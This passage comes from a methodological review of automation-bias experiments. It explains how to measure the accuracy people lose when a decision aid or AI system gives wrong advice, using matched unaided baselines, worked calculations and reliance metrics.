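| Failures per person | Aided trials needed at 90% reliability | Standard error of one person's cost | Chance that a true cost of 16 points shows up as zero or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 17 points | 26% |
| 40 | 400 | 9 points | 4% |
| 120 | 1,200 | 5 points | less than 1% |

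If wrong advice lowered everyone's accuracy by 16 points and each person received it on 10 trials, about a quarter of them would seem unaffected. A researcher might wrongly conclude that these people are immune to bad advice.

Chance error is smaller in group averages than in individual results because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Over 24 people with 120 failures each, it is about 1 point. With 10 failures each, it would be about 3.5 points, still small enough to detect an average drop in accuracy of 16 points. Real differences between people add uncertainty to both figures.

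Noise also weakens measured correlations. Suppose the accuracy people truly lose when the aid fails has a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.9 with the accuracy they gain when it is right. An experiment would find a correlation of about 0.8 with 120 failures per person, but only 0.45 with 10 (own calculation, ignoring the much smaller error in the gain). With only 10 failures per person, Strickland and colleagues might have concluded that gains and losses were only loosely related.

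Very reliable aids are the hardest to study this way. An aid that is right 99% of the time would have to give 12,000 recommendations to produce 120 failures. At 600 aided trials per session, each participant would need to attend 20 sessions instead of two.

### Choosing targets in a simulated battle

*Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* (Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues, 2012) used a military task more complicated than judging pairs of aircraft. Participants saw a map of enemy and friendly units and had ten seconds to pick the most dangerous of three enemy units and the best of six artillery units to attack it. An aid recommended a pair, and participants could click a button to check the distances between the recommended units.

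The 100 participants came from a pool of 795 people who had taken a genetic test. Half had gene variants that go with high activity of an enzyme that turns dopamine into norepinephrine, two chemical messengers in the brain, and half had variants that go with low activity. Everyone did 50 trials without the aid, then 50 with an aid that was always right, then 200 with an aid that was wrong on 40 of them. The last two rows of the table are own calculations from the published averages:

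| | High enzyme activity | Low enzyme activity |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the aid | 82.5% | 83.9% |
| Accuracy with correct advice (80% reliable aid) | 90.6% | 90.8% |
| Accuracy with wrong advice | 75.4% | 86.5% |
| Correct-advice benefit | 8.1 points | 6.9 points |
| Failure cost | 7.1 points | −2.6 points |

Parasuraman and colleagues measured bias as the drop in accuracy from trials with correct advice to trials with wrong advice. The drop was 15.2 points in the high-activity group and 4.3 points in the low-activity group. In the high-activity group, more than half of the drop arose because correct advice raised accuracy above the unaided level. The low-activity group was no less accurate with wrong advice than with no advice.

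These unaided trials were not truly matched, because they were not paired with particular failures and always came first. Participants therefore had more practice by the time the aid began to fail. If practice alone would have raised unaided accuracy by 5 points, the accuracy losses from the aid's failures would be about 12 and 2 points instead. Participants also had a button for checking distances only when they had the aid, so they had some extra help even when its advice was wrong. On the other hand, 50 correct recommendations in a row may have made people too willing to accept the next ones.

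The difference between the groups is more reliable than the loss measured in either group, because both groups went through the same sequence and were about equally accurate without the aid. The link to the gene is less certain. Parasuraman and colleagues call for replication in larger samples and note that research on other genes of this kind has given weak and inconsistent results.

The difference between the two groups, whatever its cause, qualifies the correlation of 0.79. Both groups gained about the same from correct advice, but their losses from wrong advice differed by almost 10 points. The low-activity group checked wrong recommendations more than twice as often as the high-activity group, while both groups rarely checked correct ones. People can apparently avoid much of the loss without giving up the benefit if they check the recommendations that are wrong.

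The effect on time also differed from the aircraft experiment. People in both groups decided faster with the aid than without it, although wrong advice slowed them down compared with correct advice.

### Matching faces

*Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) reports five experiments on judging whether two photographs show the same person. In the first, participants judged 84 pairs of faces without help, then 84 other pairs with a line of text giving a simulated system's answer. The system was wrong on two of the second 84 pairs, one showing the same person and one showing different people. A control group judged both sets without help.

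Half the participants saw one set of faces first and half saw the other. Each pair that the system got wrong had therefore also appeared unaided, but to other participants and in the first half of the session. The trials were matched by item, and not by person or position. The control group makes up for some of this, because its change from the first half to the second shows how accuracy on the same pairs would have moved without the system:

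Failure cost = change in the control group − change in the aided group

On pairs showing the same person, accuracy fell by 5 points with the wrong answer but rose by 5 in the control group, a difference of 10 points. On pairs showing different people, it fell by 15 points with the wrong answer and by 3 in the control group, a difference of 12. Without the control group, the wrong answers would have seemed three times as harmful on pairs showing different people as on pairs showing the same person.

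These averages come from four pairs of faces, two in each set. Accuracy fell by about 22 points on one pair, rose by about 1 on another, and fell by about 16 and 9 on the other two (own calculations from the published changes). Other faces could easily have given different averages. Strickland and colleagues spread the aid's failures for each participant over 120 pairs of aircraft, so no single pair had much influence.

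The fifth experiment compared two systems that were both right on 90.5% of pairs. One made its errors on very easy pairs, which at least 89% of earlier participants had judged correctly, and the other on the pairs that people find hardest. Wrong answers lowered accuracy on both kinds of pair, but more on the hard ones. Accuracy on the easy pairs had much further to drop, so a lack of room to fall cannot explain the difference. Carragher and Hancock suggest that people rely more on the system when they are unsure of their own answer.

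They also tested a system that was right on only 54.8% of pairs. Overall accuracy was 73.9% alone and 73.6% with the system, and the result was similar when participants did not know how unreliable it was. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, likewise found that aids with 85% and 96% reliability helped people tell signals apart but an aid with 60% reliability did not. These results don't show that people ignored the poor aids, because gains on the trials an aid got right could almost exactly offset losses on the trials it got wrong.

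### Sorting shapes

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty. Thirty-six students judged whether each of four shapes, two easy and two hard, was closer to a circle or an ellipse. Each student did 400 trials with an aid that was right 82% of the time, 400 with one that was right half the time, and 400 unaided, in separate sessions whose order varied between students.

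The aided and unaided sessions used the same four shapes as stimuli. Zhang and colleagues did not pair failures with unaided trials at the same position, but the random order of trials and the varied order of sessions should even out the effects of practice and fatigue on average.

Accuracy was lower with wrong advice than with correct advice when it came from the 82% aid, but not significantly so when it came from the 50% aid. Over both aids, the gap was 8 points for hard shapes and 4 for easy ones. These gaps combine the benefit and the failure cost. When the aid's failures fall on items of the same difficulty as its successes, overall accuracy can help to separate them (own derivation):

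Failure cost = reliability × gap − overall gain from the aid

In the aircraft experiment, this gives the expected failure cost of 0.9 × 21 − 2.9 = 16 points. On the hard shapes, overall accuracy was about 1 point higher with the 82% aid than without help. The gap with that aid was probably at least 8 points, because the 50% aid had less effect. If so, the failure cost was at least roughly 0.82 × 8 − 1 ≈ 6 points.

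Even that is probably too low. Zhang and colleagues excluded four students who were right on fewer than half of the hard trials with wrong advice from the 82% aid, judging that they were not actively engaged in the task. But because each trial had two possible answers, these students were excluded for accepting the wrong advice more than half the time. Suppose wrong advice lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points for the other 32 students and by 50 points for these four. Including them would raise the average loss to about 11 points. Researchers could avoid this problem by excluding people for poor unaided performance instead, as Strickland and colleagues did with one participant.

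Zhang and colleagues compared aided response times with those from the unaided session, using a measure of efficiency based on the full distribution of times. Correct advice made no significant difference to efficiency. Wrong advice reduced it on easy shapes, whichever aid it came from, but did not significantly reduce it on hard ones.

A second experiment, with another 36 students, mixed the two aids and the unaided trials at random within each session. Wrong advice reduced efficiency on both easy and hard shapes, and correct advice again did not improve it. The effect of wrong advice on accuracy no longer clearly depended on which aid gave it, perhaps because the students found it hard to keep track of two aids at once.

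## Silent aids compared with aids that give wrong advice

Nearly all the aids described so far gave an answer on every trial, so they could fail only by giving a wrong one. An aid that monitors for problems can also fail by not reporting one. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended what to do.

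In the experiment described in *Automation*, Skitka's 1998 report for NASA, 80 students used a joystick to keep a moving target lined up with a symbol for their aircraft while watching for 100 events. The events were spread over eight flights of about eight minutes each. When the aircraft passed a marker on a map, the students had to press one of two buttons, depending on the marker's colour. When a gauge went into its red zone, they had ten seconds to press that gauge's button, or a reset button if three gauges went red together.

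Half of the students had an aid that announced events and told them how to respond. They knew that it could miss events or give wrong instructions, while the gauges and the map were always right. The aid gave no message on six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it.

The difference of 38 percentage points accounts for more than nine tenths of the aided students' omission errors (own calculation from the published averages). The aid accounted for a smaller share of errors in the air traffic control experiment, where people made more mistakes without it.

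Skitka counted any response as noticing the event, even if the student pressed the wrong button. The 38 points are therefore a difference in detection, which may not equal the difference in accuracy. On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, only the right response counted, and unaided students were right 82% of the time. Aided students noticed only 59% of the six critical events, so they were right on at most 59%. If unaided students, who noticed 97% of these events, were right on 82% of them, the difference in accuracy would be at least 22 points (own calculation).

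The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they followed the target, and they reported similar effort, so being busy flying better does not explain why the aided students missed events. The aided students also believed that the aid missed some events. On average, they estimated that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%.

### Pressing the wrong button without being told to

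In six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, or 65%. Only one student followed none of them, and almost a quarter followed all six.

Skitka did not compare these commission errors with a manual condition, reasoning that they are logically possible only with an aid. Following an instruction does require an aid by definition, but people can press the wrong button without being told to. If the aid says to press the red button as the aircraft passes a blue marker, the manual counterpart is the same marker with no instruction, where a student might press red anyway or press nothing.

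The same comparison works for false alarms. If the aid reports that a gauge is in its red zone when it is not, the matched trial has the same gauge readings at the same moment but no report. The correct response is not to press the button, though unaided students will occasionally press it. In both cases, the experimenter compares how often people respond correctly with and without the aid, and does not need to determine whether anyone followed it.

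Skitka's averages give a rough lower limit on how much accuracy was lost to wrong instructions. Aided students followed the instruction on 65% of the events where it was wrong, so they were right on at most 35%. If unaided students would have been right on 82% of these events, as they were on the 88 ordinary ones, the loss was at least 47 percentage points. If they would almost never have made these mistakes, it was at least about 65 points (own calculations).

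The lack of a counterpart also affected the overall scores. Unaided students were right on 83.68 of the 100 events and on 71.85 of the 88 ordinary ones, which leaves 11.83 right answers on the 12 special events. On average they missed 0.18 of the six unannounced events, so Skitka apparently counted the other six as right for everyone in this group (own calculation from the published averages). Aided students lost a point whenever they followed a wrong instruction. They still did better overall, with 88.67 right, and their advantage might have been slightly larger if Skitka had scored the unaided group's responses to the other six events.

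Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) made the comparison directly in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. An alarm went off whenever the system developed a fault, and the students had to find the cause and order the right repair. Fourteen worked without an aid. The other 42 had one of three aids, all of which diagnosed the fault. One aid also listed the actions to take, and another carried them out if the student agreed.

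After 18 correct diagnoses in the main session, the aid gave a wrong one. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 (43%) followed it, with no significant difference between the three aids. In the manual group, which had no aid, 13 of 14 students diagnosed the same fault correctly. If every student who rejected the wrong diagnosis found the right one, accuracy was about 36 percentage points lower with an aid than without (95% confidence interval roughly 8 to 52, own calculations). The interval is wide because the manual group gave only 14 answers.

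The manual group sometimes receives the same bad information as the aided groups. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes an experiment on steering a robotic arm past obstacles. Some people steered by hand, some followed a guidance line on the screen, and some supervised an autopilot that followed the line. After six trials without problems, the line led towards a table, and the people steering by hand received wrong coordinates on the same trial.

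The baseline in that experiment is therefore how well people steer by hand with bad data. Compared with this, the faulty guidance line did little extra harm, while the faulty autopilot did much more. If the people steering by hand had received correct coordinates, the measured harm would also have included the harm that bad data does with or without automation. Either baseline is defensible. The bad-data baseline suits cases in which the data would be wrong anyway, such as a broken sensor, and the correct-data baseline suits cases in which the automation introduces the error.

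### Dividing the cost between dependence and the false message

An aid that gives wrong advice could do harm in two ways. People who are used to the aid may pay less attention to the task, which would hurt their performance even if the aid gave no advice. The wrong advice also points them to a wrong answer. To separate the two effects, an experiment needs a manual condition, a condition in which the aid unexpectedly gives no advice, and one in which it unexpectedly gives wrong advice.

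In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015), participants diagnosed faults in a simulation. An aid worked perfectly for several trials, then gave no advice to one group and wrong advice to another. A control group worked without an aid. Missing advice made people slower and somewhat less accurate, while wrong advice reduced accuracy much more.

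Each group experienced only one kind of failure, and it came as a surprise. Earlier comparisons of missing and wrong advice had not kept people's expectations equal. For example, someone who has just seen the advice disappear may be on guard when a wrong recommendation follows, which would make wrong advice look less harmful than it is.

With three such conditions, the cost of wrong advice splits into two parts:

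Failure cost = (manual accuracy − accuracy with a silent aid) + (accuracy with a silent aid − accuracy with wrong advice)

The drop in accuracy from working without an aid to working when a familiar aid is unexpectedly silent estimates the effect of depending on it. The further drop when the aid is wrong estimates the effect of the false message. Suppose, with invented numbers, that airport officers are right on 95% of bags without the software. Once they are used to it, they are right on 89% of bags when the label unexpectedly fails to appear and on 70% when the label is wrong. The total drop is 25 points, of which 6 come from dependence and 19 from the false label.

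The formula resembles the earlier one for unaided trials mixed into an aided block. But people in a mixed block know that some trials come without advice, whereas people whose aid goes silent don't expect it. The first bracket is therefore likely to be larger when the silence is unexpected.

The split is valid only if all three conditions present the same event at the same point in the session, and the two aided groups have the same experience with the aid until it fails. The groups also have to be equally skilled on average, which random assignment achieves if the groups are large enough.

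Skitka's figures do not meet these conditions. Her aided students made errors on 41% of the events without a message and 65% of those with a wrong instruction. These were different events, and she scored them differently, so the gap in error rates may not be due to the false messages. She counted pressing the wrong button as a commission error if a message had instructed it, but not as an omission error if there was no message, because the student had still "noticed" the event.

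The split also requires that people learn nothing from the aid's silence. In the life-support simulation, the alarm goes off at every fault, so a missing diagnosis would be obvious and would not suggest any particular answer. In the flight task, the aid normally gave no message when nothing was wrong, so when it failed to announce an event, its silence amounted to a false "all clear" for the students. The 38 points therefore include the effect of a misleading signal as well as that of dependence.

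An obvious silence can cause the opposite problem. If a label fails to appear beside an X-ray image, the officer may realise that the software has broken down and examine the bag more carefully than usual. This raises accuracy with the silent aid, so the experiment will underestimate the harm from dependence and overestimate the harm from the false message by the same amount.

Even with a perfectly neutral silence, the two parts are not separate causes that simply add up. A wrong label probably does more harm to an officer who has got used to glancing at the image than to one who still examines it closely. Suppose that another group of officers, new to the software, also receives wrong labels:

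| | No label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Officers new to the software | 95% | 85% |
| Officers used to the software | 89% | 70% |

A false label lowers accuracy by 10 points among the new officers and by 19 among those used to the software. The formula follows the bottom row, which attributes 6 of the 25 points to dependence and 19 to the false label. Following the top row first would attribute 10 points to the false label and 15 to dependence. The 9-point difference arises only when officers are both used to the software and misled by it, and the formula counts all of it as an effect of the false label.

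Wickens and colleagues had the three conditions needed for the formula but not the fourth. Their result therefore shows that wrong advice is worse than missing advice for people who have learned to expect good advice, but not how much the same wrong advice would mislead a newcomer.

### What dependence includes

Wickens gives several reasons why people cope badly when automation fails unexpectedly. They may not notice that anything is wrong because they have stopped monitoring. They may not understand the state of a system they have not been operating themselves. After long use of automation, they may also lose the skill to do the task by hand. All of these would lower accuracy with a silent aid, so they belong to the first bracket.

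In the last part of their experiment, Manzey and colleagues took the aid away, and the students had to diagnose all the faults themselves. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from their accuracy before they used the aid, so two hours of automated diagnosis had probably not weakened this skill much.

Between the first manual part and the last, students who had used the aid that carried out the repairs got slightly worse at keeping the oxygen level in range, while students with the other two aids improved. Practice should have helped everyone, so having the work done for them may have kept the first group from improving.

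In that last part the students worked without the aid for a whole 40-minute block, so they could return to diagnosing every fault from the start. People cannot prepare in this way when an aid fails silently in the middle of an aided block. If accuracy dropped when an aid unexpectedly gave no advice but was normal after the experimenter withdrew the aid, that would suggest a lapse in monitoring more than a loss of skill.

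Bowden, Long and Loft compared people's responses to an automation failure in simulated air traffic control with their responses to an identical event under manual control. People took longer to intervene after the automation failed, even though they began using a checking tool just as early, so the delay must have come after they started checking.

How well people cope when an aid fails also depends on how good they are at the task. In *Operator selection for human-automation teaming*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024) tested how well people could judge unaided whether pairs of aircraft would conflict, then had them supervise automation that detected and resolved conflicts for them, partly or fully. Those with better manual skill intervened faster and more accurately when the automation failed, although much of the variation between people remained unexplained. So if one of two groups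 happens to contain more people with poor manual skill, its aid will look more harmful than it is.

Dependence on an aid and false messages from it need different design remedies. Wickens and colleagues recommend that an aid indicate when it is less confident, because wrong advice did more damage than missing advice. The airport software could do this by displaying "unsure" on some bags. Withholding doubtful announcements would not work for an aid like the one in the flight task, because its users would take a missing message to mean that all was well.

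### When the aid fails only once

In the experiments on life support and fault diagnosis, each person in the comparison saw the aid fail only once, but Strickland and colleagues made their aid fail 120 times for each participant. Their participants had seen dozens of failures by the middle of the first session, so a new one was no longer a surprise.

Wickens argues that people respond especially badly to an aid's first failure because they do not expect it. He describes experiments with 48 people who had worked in air traffic control. They used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart, and for several blocks its recommendations were always right. Then it recommended a manoeuvre that would have brought an aircraft too close to a third one. People performed much worse on this first failure than they did without the aid, but the drop was smaller for those who had an extra display showing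 the aircraft from the side.

In *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance*, Clegg, Vieane and colleagues (2014) had participants rely on an aid through several routine faults in a simulated process, then made it fail twice in quick succession. When the aid first failed, participants were significantly worse at diagnosing and managing the fault. Instructions meant to make some of them more attentive had comparatively little effect.

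Experiments with a single failure are also a practical way to study very reliable aids, because collecting many failures from such an aid takes thousands of trials. A single-failure experiment needs only enough correct advice for people to get used to the aid. It can then estimate how much the first failure lowers a group's accuracy, compared with a group that faces the same event without the aid.

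That estimate needs many people because each person gives only one right or wrong answer. Suppose the true accuracies are 89% without an aid and 73% with wrong advice, as in the air traffic control experiment. A researcher would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference (own calculation, at the usual 5% significance level). Strickland and colleagues detected it with 24 people in total.

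Researchers can learn almost nothing about a person from a single answer. In the life-support experiment, 43% of aided students followed the wrong diagnosis. It could be that 43% of students would always follow such a diagnosis and the rest never would, or that every student had a 43% chance of following it. Only the first possibility would be a reason to select or retrain certain people. Researchers can distinguish the two only by observing how each student responds to repeated failures of the aid.

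For the same reason, researchers cannot tell from a single failure whether the people who gain most from correct advice also lose most from wrong advice. They also cannot separate the effect of failure in general from the effect of that specific failure. The life-support aid gave one wrong diagnosis for one fault. A less plausible diagnosis might have misled hardly anyone, and the manual group controls only for how hard the fault is, not for how convincing the wrong answer looks. Researchers could give different participants different failures, each with its own manual counterpart, but they would then have few answers for each failure.

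In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students supervise automation through 30 aircraft conflicts, six of which it missed without warning. For half of the students, the automation resolved the conflicts itself. For the others, it only highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths. The students with highlighting stepped in faster after a missed conflict.

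The automation failed six times for each student, so Griffiths and colleagues could compare each student's performance across failures. Students resolved fewer of the conflicts the automation missed when their workload or fatigue was above their own average, and more when their trust in the automation was above their own average. But they did not do the main scenarios manually, so we cannot calculate how much less accurate they were when the automation failed than when they worked without it. A tired student might have missed more conflicts even without the automation.

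*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, which studies drivers whose automated steering fails without warning, explains that a reliable estimate requires several failures of the same kind. But drivers who meet the same few failures repeatedly may become practised at handling them, and so respond better than a driver would on an ordinary road.

Manzey and colleagues examined this effect of experience in a second experiment with 88 students. Some received a wrong diagnosis at the start, while others received only correct ones until the critical failure at the end. The number of correct diagnoses before that failure also varied, from five to twenty. Seeing the aid fail had a stronger effect than seeing it work well. An average over 120 failures may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of the first, which may overstate the harm from later ones.

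## Matching when an AI system fails on the harder items

Experimenters who simulate an aid can spread its errors at random over easy and hard items. A real AI system often makes errors on items that people also find hard, so people would be less accurate on those items than on others even if the advice had no effect.

Suppose airport officers inspect 800 easy bags and 200 murky ones. On their own, they are right on 97% of the easy bags and 65% of the murky ones. The software mislabels 16 easy bags and 84 murky ones, and the officers take no notice of its labels:

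| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Easy bags | 784 | 16 |
| Murky bags | 116 | 84 |
| Accuracy without the software | 93% | 70% |
| Accuracy with the software | 93% | 70% |

The officers are 23 points less accurate on the bags that the software gets wrong, but the failure cost is zero.

Differences in difficulty can also hide the harm from wrong advice. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* that AI systems sometimes fail on tasks people find easy, such as counting the letters in a common word. Suppose the software mislabels 100 easy bags and no murky ones. Unaided officers would be right on 97% of the mislabelled bags and 90% of the rest. If wrong labels lowered accuracy by 7 points and right labels made no difference, officers with the software would be right on 90% of bags in both sets,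 and the wrong labels would seem harmless without the unaided baseline.

Xu and colleagues found both patterns. Across all their test questions, most unaided people gave the right answer on roughly 60% of the questions that GPT-5-mini answered correctly, but on only 29% of the others (own calculation from the published averages). But in one set of fact-finding questions, the 12 that people got right and the model got wrong were all simple, such as one asking for the oldest film that Catherine Deneuve had produced.

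Comparing against matched trials without the aid removes the direct effect of difficulty, but the drop in accuracy caused by wrong advice may still depend on how hard the items are. In Carragher and Hancock's experiments, wrong advice reduced accuracy more on face pairs that people found hard to match. The drop measured with randomly scattered errors may therefore be smaller than the drop caused by a real system that fails mostly on hard items.

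People might also use a system differently depending on where it fails. Anthis and colleagues found little sign of this among 577 people who watched an AI tool draw diagrams and then bid to use it. The average bid was $0.23 among those who had seen it fail on simple diagrams and $0.25 among those who had seen it fail on complex ones, and the difference was not significant.

### Other people's answers or a person's own first answer

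The baseline has to come from the same items the AI system got wrong. Experimenters can have other people answer those items without the system, or have each person answer every item before seeing the system's advice.

An unaided comparison group controls for difficulty without anyone having to measure it. This assumes that both groups would have done equally well without the system, so they need random assignment and equal pay, instructions and practice.

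Both groups also have to answer the same items. If people can skip items, those with the system may attempt hard ones that the others leave out. An unaided group provides only averages, so researchers cannot tell from it whether a particular person who followed wrong advice would have been right alone.

In some studies, people answer each question before and after receiving advice, a procedure researchers call the judge-advisor system, as in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026). The first answer can show how accurate a person is without advice, assuming they would have given the same answer if no advice were available.

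People who expect advice may put less effort into their first answer, which would make the accuracy lost to wrong advice look too small. They may also correct slips when they look at an item again, with or without advice, which would have the same effect. Experimenters can measure the benefit of a second look by asking another group to answer twice without advice.

Answering before seeing the advice may also change how people use it. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) describe three techniques, including requiring a first answer, that Zana Buçinca and colleagues used to make people think before accepting AI advice. The techniques reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations of the advice did. *Thinking Twice* (2026) predicts that people who answer first will solve more brain teasers than people who have an AI system from the start.

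If answering first protects people, an experiment with first answers will underestimate the harm from an aid that displays its advice immediately. Experimenters could check this by using three groups. With invented numbers, accuracy on the bags that the airport software mislabels might be:

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Officers without the software | 72% |
| Officers who answer first: before seeing the label | 70% |
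| Officers who answer first: after seeing the label | 62% |
| Officers who see the label from the start | 55% |

The first-answer method measures an accuracy loss of 8 points from wrong labels, but officers who see the label from the start lose 17 points. Of the 9-point difference, 2 points arise because officers do slightly worse on a first answer when they know a label is coming. The other 7 arise because officers who have already answered are better at resisting the wrong label.

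### Fact-checking with nine kinds of assistance

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) compared nine ways of presenting an AI system's work, using an unaided group as the baseline. Participants recruited online judged whether sentences written by Google's chatbot were accurate. The AI system split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict.

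Jain and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, ran the system 50 times on each sentence and used its most common verdict. They measured the system's confidence as the share of valid runs that gave this verdict. The main comparison covers 280 sentences on which its confidence was 62% or lower. The system was right on 60.5% of them and wrong on the rest, about 110 sentences (own calculation).

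Ten separate groups, with an average of 72 people each, took part. One group worked unaided and the others saw different parts of the system's output. For four of the groups, accuracy was as follows (the figures marked "about" are own conversions from the published regression coefficients):

| | System's verdict right | System's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
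| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 43% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | about 46% |

Unaided people were about 10 points less accurate on the sentences the system got wrong than on those it got right, even though the system had low confidence in all 280. Choosing items on which a system is unsure therefore does not make the items it gets right and the items it gets wrong equally hard for people.

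Evidence, reasoning and verdicts together raised accuracy by about 15 points when the verdict was right and lowered it by about 19 when it was wrong. Overall accuracy was 69.8%, not significantly different from the unaided group's 67.3%.

Search results and evidence without a verdict raised accuracy by 8 points when the system was right and did not lower it when the system was wrong. Within this group, accuracy was still 15.3 points lower on the sentences that the system got wrong. Using the earlier formula, this gap consists of (own calculation from the published averages):

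15.3 = 8.0 (correct-advice benefit) − 2.5 (failure cost) + 9.8 (difference in unaided accuracy)

People with the evidence did slightly better than unaided people, so the estimated loss in accuracy is negative. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 11 (own calculation, from the precision of the other estimates). The data are therefore compatible with some harm, but they rule out a loss as large as the one from the full output.

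Some other kinds of assistance also lowered accuracy when the system was wrong. Showing only the verdict and the confidence score lowered it by about 9 points (own conversion). Neither search results alone nor a debate format with one argument for each verdict changed accuracy significantly. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored these two. The debate had twice as much text as the next longest kind of assistance.

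### A wrong verdict can come with sound evidence

Jain and colleagues divided the sentences by whether the system's final verdict was right, which they acknowledge as a limitation. The system may quote a reliable source accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion. People who see only the quotation then receive good evidence on a trial that counts as a system failure.

For example, the system might check the claim that phosphorus feeds algae, quote a textbook that confirms it, but still label the claim inaccurate. The label is wrong advice, but people who see only the quotation get useful information. The result of 64.0% against 61.5% therefore does not show that people can resist misleading evidence. To test that, experimenters would have to judge the evidence for each sentence separately, then compare people who see the evidence with people who don't on the sentences where it is misleading.

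Showing evidence without verdicts may still be a good design, because users don't see the system's wrong conclusions. But in a later round, people from the same pool had become better at the task, and evidence no longer improved their accuracy significantly. Showing them the full output, with verdicts and confidence, lowered their overall accuracy.

The later round also shows why the unaided group has to work at the same time as the aided groups. Unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last. If Jain and colleagues had compared aided people in the last round with unaided people in the first, they could have mistaken up to 7.6 points of improvement from practice for help from the system.

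Pay can also change unaided accuracy. When Jain and colleagues offered a bonus for accuracy, unaided people were right on 67.1% of the sentences that the system got wrong, up from about 61%. Among people offered the bonus, those who saw the reasoning and verdicts were about 27 points less accurate than those without the aid (own conversion from the published coefficient). If only the aided group had been offered the bonus, the loss would have looked about 6 points smaller.

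### Following wrong answers without losing accuracy

In Xu and colleagues' experiment, participants were no less accurate on average with assistance than without it on the questions that GPT-5-mini got wrong. Yet they adopted one of its suggestions 61.0% of the time on those questions, which Xu and colleagues cite as further evidence of overreliance.

The high rate of adoption did not necessarily reduce accuracy. Unaided people were wrong about 81% of the time on these questions, so most of those who took a wrong suggestion would probably have been wrong without it. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of assistance runs from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 12.7, so a large average loss is unlikely.

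A suggestion could also be right on a question that counted as a failure, so, as in the fact-checking experiment, the label for a trial did not always describe what people saw. Xu and colleagues decided whether the model was right from the most common of 20 answers, but they generated the two suggestions separately and let the model search the web for them. People who adopted a suggestion on the "wrong" questions were right 22.0% of the time, so some of those suggestions must have been right.

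Xu and colleagues contrast this 22.0% with the 28.9% accuracy of people who rejected the suggestions. That comparison cannot show that adopting a suggestion lowered accuracy, because people chose when to adopt one. Someone who already knows the answer has more reason to reject a wrong suggestion than someone who has no idea. Even the people who adopted suggestions were slightly more accurate than the unaided group, who answered 19.3% of these questions correctly.

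Even if the average effect is near zero, suggestions could still harm accuracy on some questions and improve it on others. Xu and colleagues searched for individual cases and found 15 questions on which both suggestions were wrong, most unaided people were right, and most assisted people were wrong. Some of these questions were tedious, and they think people used the suggestion as a shortcut. Others were more subjective, such as interpreting a joke, and they think people trusted the suggestion too much.

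Some of these reversals are probably due to chance, because the analysis used at most three answers per question from each group. If everyone had a 40% chance of answering a question correctly, with or without suggestions, the majority of three unaided people would be right and the majority of three assisted people wrong on about 23% of questions (own calculation). To find out whether the suggestions did harm, researchers would need to also count reversals in the other direction, or collect many more answers per question.

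### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

First answers let researchers separate people who gave up a right answer from people who never had one. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that this matters ethically. A doctor who would have found a cancer but misses it because of wrong AI advice is in a different position from one who would have missed it anyway. They propose two measures:

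Relative AI reliance = cases where a wrong first answer becomes right after correct advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice

Relative self-reliance = cases where a right first answer stays right after wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Suppose an officer's first answer is right on 60 of the 100 bags that the software mislabels, and the officer keeps 45 of those answers after seeing the label. Relative self-reliance is 45/60, or 75%. If the officer's first answer is wrong on 50 correctly labelled bags, and the officer corrects 20 of those answers after seeing the label, relative AI reliance is 20/50, or 40%.

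Both measures exclude cases where the person's first answer already matches the advice, because these give no evidence of reliance. Schemmer and colleagues also exclude cases where the person and the AI system are both wrong at first and the person ends up with the right answer, which they regard as a product of collaboration.

Relative self-reliance is not the failure cost. The two are related as follows (own derivation):

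Failure cost = F × (1 − relative self-reliance) − G

Here F is the share of failure trials on which the first answer is right, and G is the share on which a wrong first answer becomes right despite the wrong advice. Suppose officers keep 80% of their right first answers when the software is wrong, and G is zero. Wrong advice then lowers accuracy by 18 percentage points on easy bags, where F is 90%, but by only 4 points on very hard bags, where F is 20%, because officers have fewer right answers to lose.

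Relative self-reliance does not depend on F in this way, but item difficulty can still affect it. A right first answer on a hard item may be a lucky guess, which people give up more readily than an answer they are sure of. A system that fails mostly on hard items could therefore produce lower relative self-reliance than one that fails on easy items, even if people treat the two systems the same way.

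Raees and Papangelis found little research on how valid such measures are in different fields. Labels also vary among the schemes they list. Replacing a wrong first answer with correct advice is "correct AI reliance" in one and "beneficial over-reliance" in another.

### First answers in art, dermatology and trip planning

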